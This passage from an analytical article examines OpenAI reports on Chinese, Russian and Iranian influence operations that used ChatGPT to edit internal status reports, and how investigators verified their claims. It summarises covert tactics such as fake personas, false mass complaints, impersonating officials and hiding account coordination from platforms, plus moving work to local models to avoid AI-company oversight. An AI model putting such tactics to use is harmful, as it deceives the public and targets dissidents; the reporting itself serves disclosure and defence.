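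In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning a ChatGPT account linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". It did not say how it made the link. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit and polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert work against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad.

The drafts included figures of a kind that OpenAI's description of the Sneer Review documents lacks. According to one draft, 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms. Others mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The user described thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts.

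In one update, the user reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3 percent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. This figure is easier to believe than most because it is so unflattering. However, the unit may have presented the 150 posts as successes, and some of the shares could have come from its own accounts.

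According to Lyngaas's CNN article *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters that the Chinese effort was "industrialized". That judgement depends heavily on the user's own numbers, since OpenAI had no other source for the size of the workforce. The article called the user a law enforcement "official", but OpenAI's wording would equally fit a civilian employee or a contractor.

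### How a rare hashtag confirmed one campaign

OpenAI's best check on the user's claims concerned Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. In the middle of that month, after Takaichi criticized the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against her. The plan had six parts:

- negative comments about Takaichi
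- complaints to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration, sent from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents
- online pressure over the cost of living
- accusations of far-right leanings
- anger about US tariffs
- positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered every theme except Inner Mongolia and listed hashtags that the operation claimed to have launched, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont".

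OpenAI searched for the phrase and found a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. The posts carried memes that tied Takaichi to the far right or complained about what US tariffs were doing to Japanese farming. In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions under the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese.

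The order of events strongly suggests that the user was working with the people who posted the memes, or at least had access to their plans. The user proposed the themes in mid-October, posts on some of those themes appeared about two weeks later, and the user then described the campaign from the inside. The hashtag is weaker evidence because it shows only that the user knew about the posts, which anyone could have come across.

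The campaign reached almost nobody. By late November no version of the YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

This kind of check is harder than the one for Sneer Review, where OpenAI could search for the exact comments ChatGPT had written. None of the anti-Takaichi posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so investigators had to search for details the user had described. That works for an unusual hashtag but not for a claim as general as "we posted negative comments".

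### Claims that OpenAI could not check

Some of the other matches are weaker because the information was already public. The user described an attempt to spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone. Such material circulated in August 2023, but Voice of America's Chinese service reported on it that October, so the user could have known about it without taking part. The user also said the teams had built a website exposing personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The name the user gave matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had publicly tied to Spamouflage in 2024.

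In another case, the user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Hui's account was under restrictions in late November 2025, and OpenAI found many impostor accounts with his name and picture. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had filed the complaints or whether they had caused the restrictions, which only X could check.

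The most serious claims involved offline work. According to the user, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. In China, plain-clothes officers had supposedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then photographed them and circulated the pictures as authentic. OpenAI could not check these claims against public sources, but CNN's article included the one about immigration officials in its first sentence.

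The Takaichi campaign makes the user generally more credible, but it doesn't confirm that 300 people worked in the province. The user could have described a real campaign accurately and still exaggerated the size of their department.

### Work reports in two campaigns about American technology

In June 2026 OpenAI described two more groups of ChatGPT accounts, both likely from China. It called the first "Data Center Bandwagon" because its operators posed as Americans and complained that AI data centers were raising household electricity bills. The operators were probably members of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

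These operators had ChatGPT write and edit work reports about building accounts that would look credible and survive the platforms' enforcement. One report, which dealt only with Facebook, recommended creating personas with believable daily lives. The personas would start with lifestyle posts and commentary, then amplify one another's messages. The report also discussed buying Facebook ads, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

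This is far more ambitious than what the Sneer Review operators did on Facebook, but it may have remained a plan. The examples of the campaign's posts that OpenAI published all came from X, and OpenAI did not report finding the Facebook personas.

In the second group, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators generated comments and cartoons criticizing US tariffs and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also had ChatGPT edit work reports, but OpenAI did not describe their contents.

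The users in this group repeatedly wrote like people connected to the police. They asked, for example, for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the users belonged to. A contractor preparing assessments for a police department would use much the same vocabulary as the department.

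### A Russian operation that mostly wrote reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after a fake persona, Mia Clark. Its operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unspecified superiors, and less to generate fake material.

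In one report, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, so a school event in his honor was likely to anger people in Poland.

Outside sources support much of this account. A Peruvian outlet, *Extra*, reported that one such event took place. A Polish article about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) noted that OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The press coverage confirms the event and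 the reaction, but it can't show by itself that a fake email from Russia led the school to hold the event.

The operators also ran a supposed research organization, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that these employees apparently did not know of the Russian connection. Much of what the center published seems to have been the employees' own research. The operators also used ChatGPT for forged "leaked" documents and audio scripts, and some of the resulting false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

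OpenAI found that the operators had sometimes taken credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. This is evidence that they overstated their success, which is only a possibility for Sneer Review.

False claims of credit can also confuse attribution. According to Lautman, the Dark Clark operators claimed responsibility for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier accounts had linked the story to Politology, a Russian organization that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network. If true, the claim suggests that Politology ran Dark Clark, but the operators may have taken credit for someone else's success to please a superior, in which case the claim is weak evidence of who they were. OpenAI saw possible connections to Politology but did not attribute Dark Clark to it.

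The Iranian operators also drafted internal reports, although they mainly used ChatGPT to polish and promote articles by seven fake journalists. OpenAI thought their activity was consistent with a commercial influence campaign for hire, but could not identify the company.

### How the documents compare

| Operation | Likely authors | Intended reader | Contents | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
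| Sneer Review | Operators in China, institution unknown | Unknown | Timelines, platforms, account maintenance | Online behavior matched the procedures |
| "Cyber special operations" | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Unknown | Staffing, tactics, campaigns, results | Rare hashtag and matching themes; nothing for staffing |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably staff of a private contractor | Unknown; the clients were probably provincial governments | Building personas and avoiding detection | Matching posts on X; nothing for the Facebook plan |
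| Tech and Tariffs | Users of police terminology, institution unknown | Unknown | Unpublished | Matching posts on X; nothing for the work reports |
| Dark Clark | Operators in Russia, possibly linked to Politology | Unknown superior | Claimed results, some false | Press coverage, fact-checks and a politician's response |

The Chinese cases do little to settle who ran Sneer Review. The police user shows that someone in or near the Chinese police was willing to put reports on covert work into ChatGPT, which makes it somewhat more plausible that a police unit ran the operation. Data Center Bandwagon similarly makes a contractor somewhat more plausible. Tech and Tariffs is the closest parallel, since its users also combined political comments with police-related writing, and OpenAI could not identify their employer either.

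Police units and companies working for the government can also have the same targets. The police user and the Data Center Bandwagon operators both targeted Li Ying, a dissident better known as "Teacher Li", so a target list is a poor way to tell a police unit from a company.

The Sneer Review document mostly described procedure, while the Dark Clark operators reported results. Their reports need more checking, but they are also easier to check because a successful campaign produces newspaper articles.

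### Whether AI companies will keep seeing such documents

The day after OpenAI described Sneer Review, the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) that "next year" such operators would run their models locally and outsiders would no longer see this kind of evidence. Operators could do so with downloadable, or open-weight, models such as Llama, whose developers never see the prompts.

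Taken literally, the prediction was wrong, because the June 2026 operators were using ChatGPT for both posts and paperwork. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The latest article from the Iranian operation's fake journalists appeared in October 2026, the month OpenAI exposed them.

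But the police user claimed in one monthly report that teams in their province had experimented with local models, namely DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user's updates also described systematic use of AI, mostly on local machines, for monitoring, translation, content creation and internal documentation. If that is accurate, some of the user's colleagues were already writing their reports with models whose use OpenAI could not see.

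Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* said that the Takaichi campaign itself had probably used locally hosted Chinese models, and attributed this to OpenAI. OpenAI may have told reporters so, but its written case study says only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. Trials of DeepSeek somewhere in the province do not show that the campaign used it to write these posts.

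OpenAI's cases also can't show how many operators have stopped using ChatGPT, because the company sees only those who still use it. Its reports could look the same even if ten offices had switched to Qwen for every one that kept using ChatGPT. The 2026 cases show that not every operator has moved to local models, but a large share may have.

An operation that moves only some of its work off ChatGPT may still be found. The police user's colleagues apparently produced the anti-Takaichi posts without ChatGPT, but OpenAI found some of them because one person wanted help with a status report. Each step an operator does with a company's model gives that company's investigators another chance to notice. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian operatives had used AI as a shortcut, and that "it helped get them caught".

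Operators could avoid this by keeping their paperwork away from American chatbots, and OpenAI's reports give them good reason to, but not all of them have. OpenAI described the Sneer Review operation's performance review in June 2025, and less than five months later the police user was using ChatGPT to polish status reports. Perhaps the user had never heard of the case, or considered a banned account a small risk.

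OpenAI said it could not determine why the June 2026 operators chose American AI over Chinese models. Convenience is a likely reason. A local model needs suitable hardware and someone to set it up, while an employee with a VPN can paste a draft into ChatGPT in a minute. This would also explain why staff might use ChatGPT even if their office has its own models.

OpenAI can also lose track of operators when they switch to another company's chatbot. In July 2026 the investigative group INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to Lautman. INPACT did not link those subscriptions to Dark Clark. An operator who drafts reports in Claude leaves much the same record with Anthropic, but the public will learn about it only if Anthropic finds the account and decides to publish.
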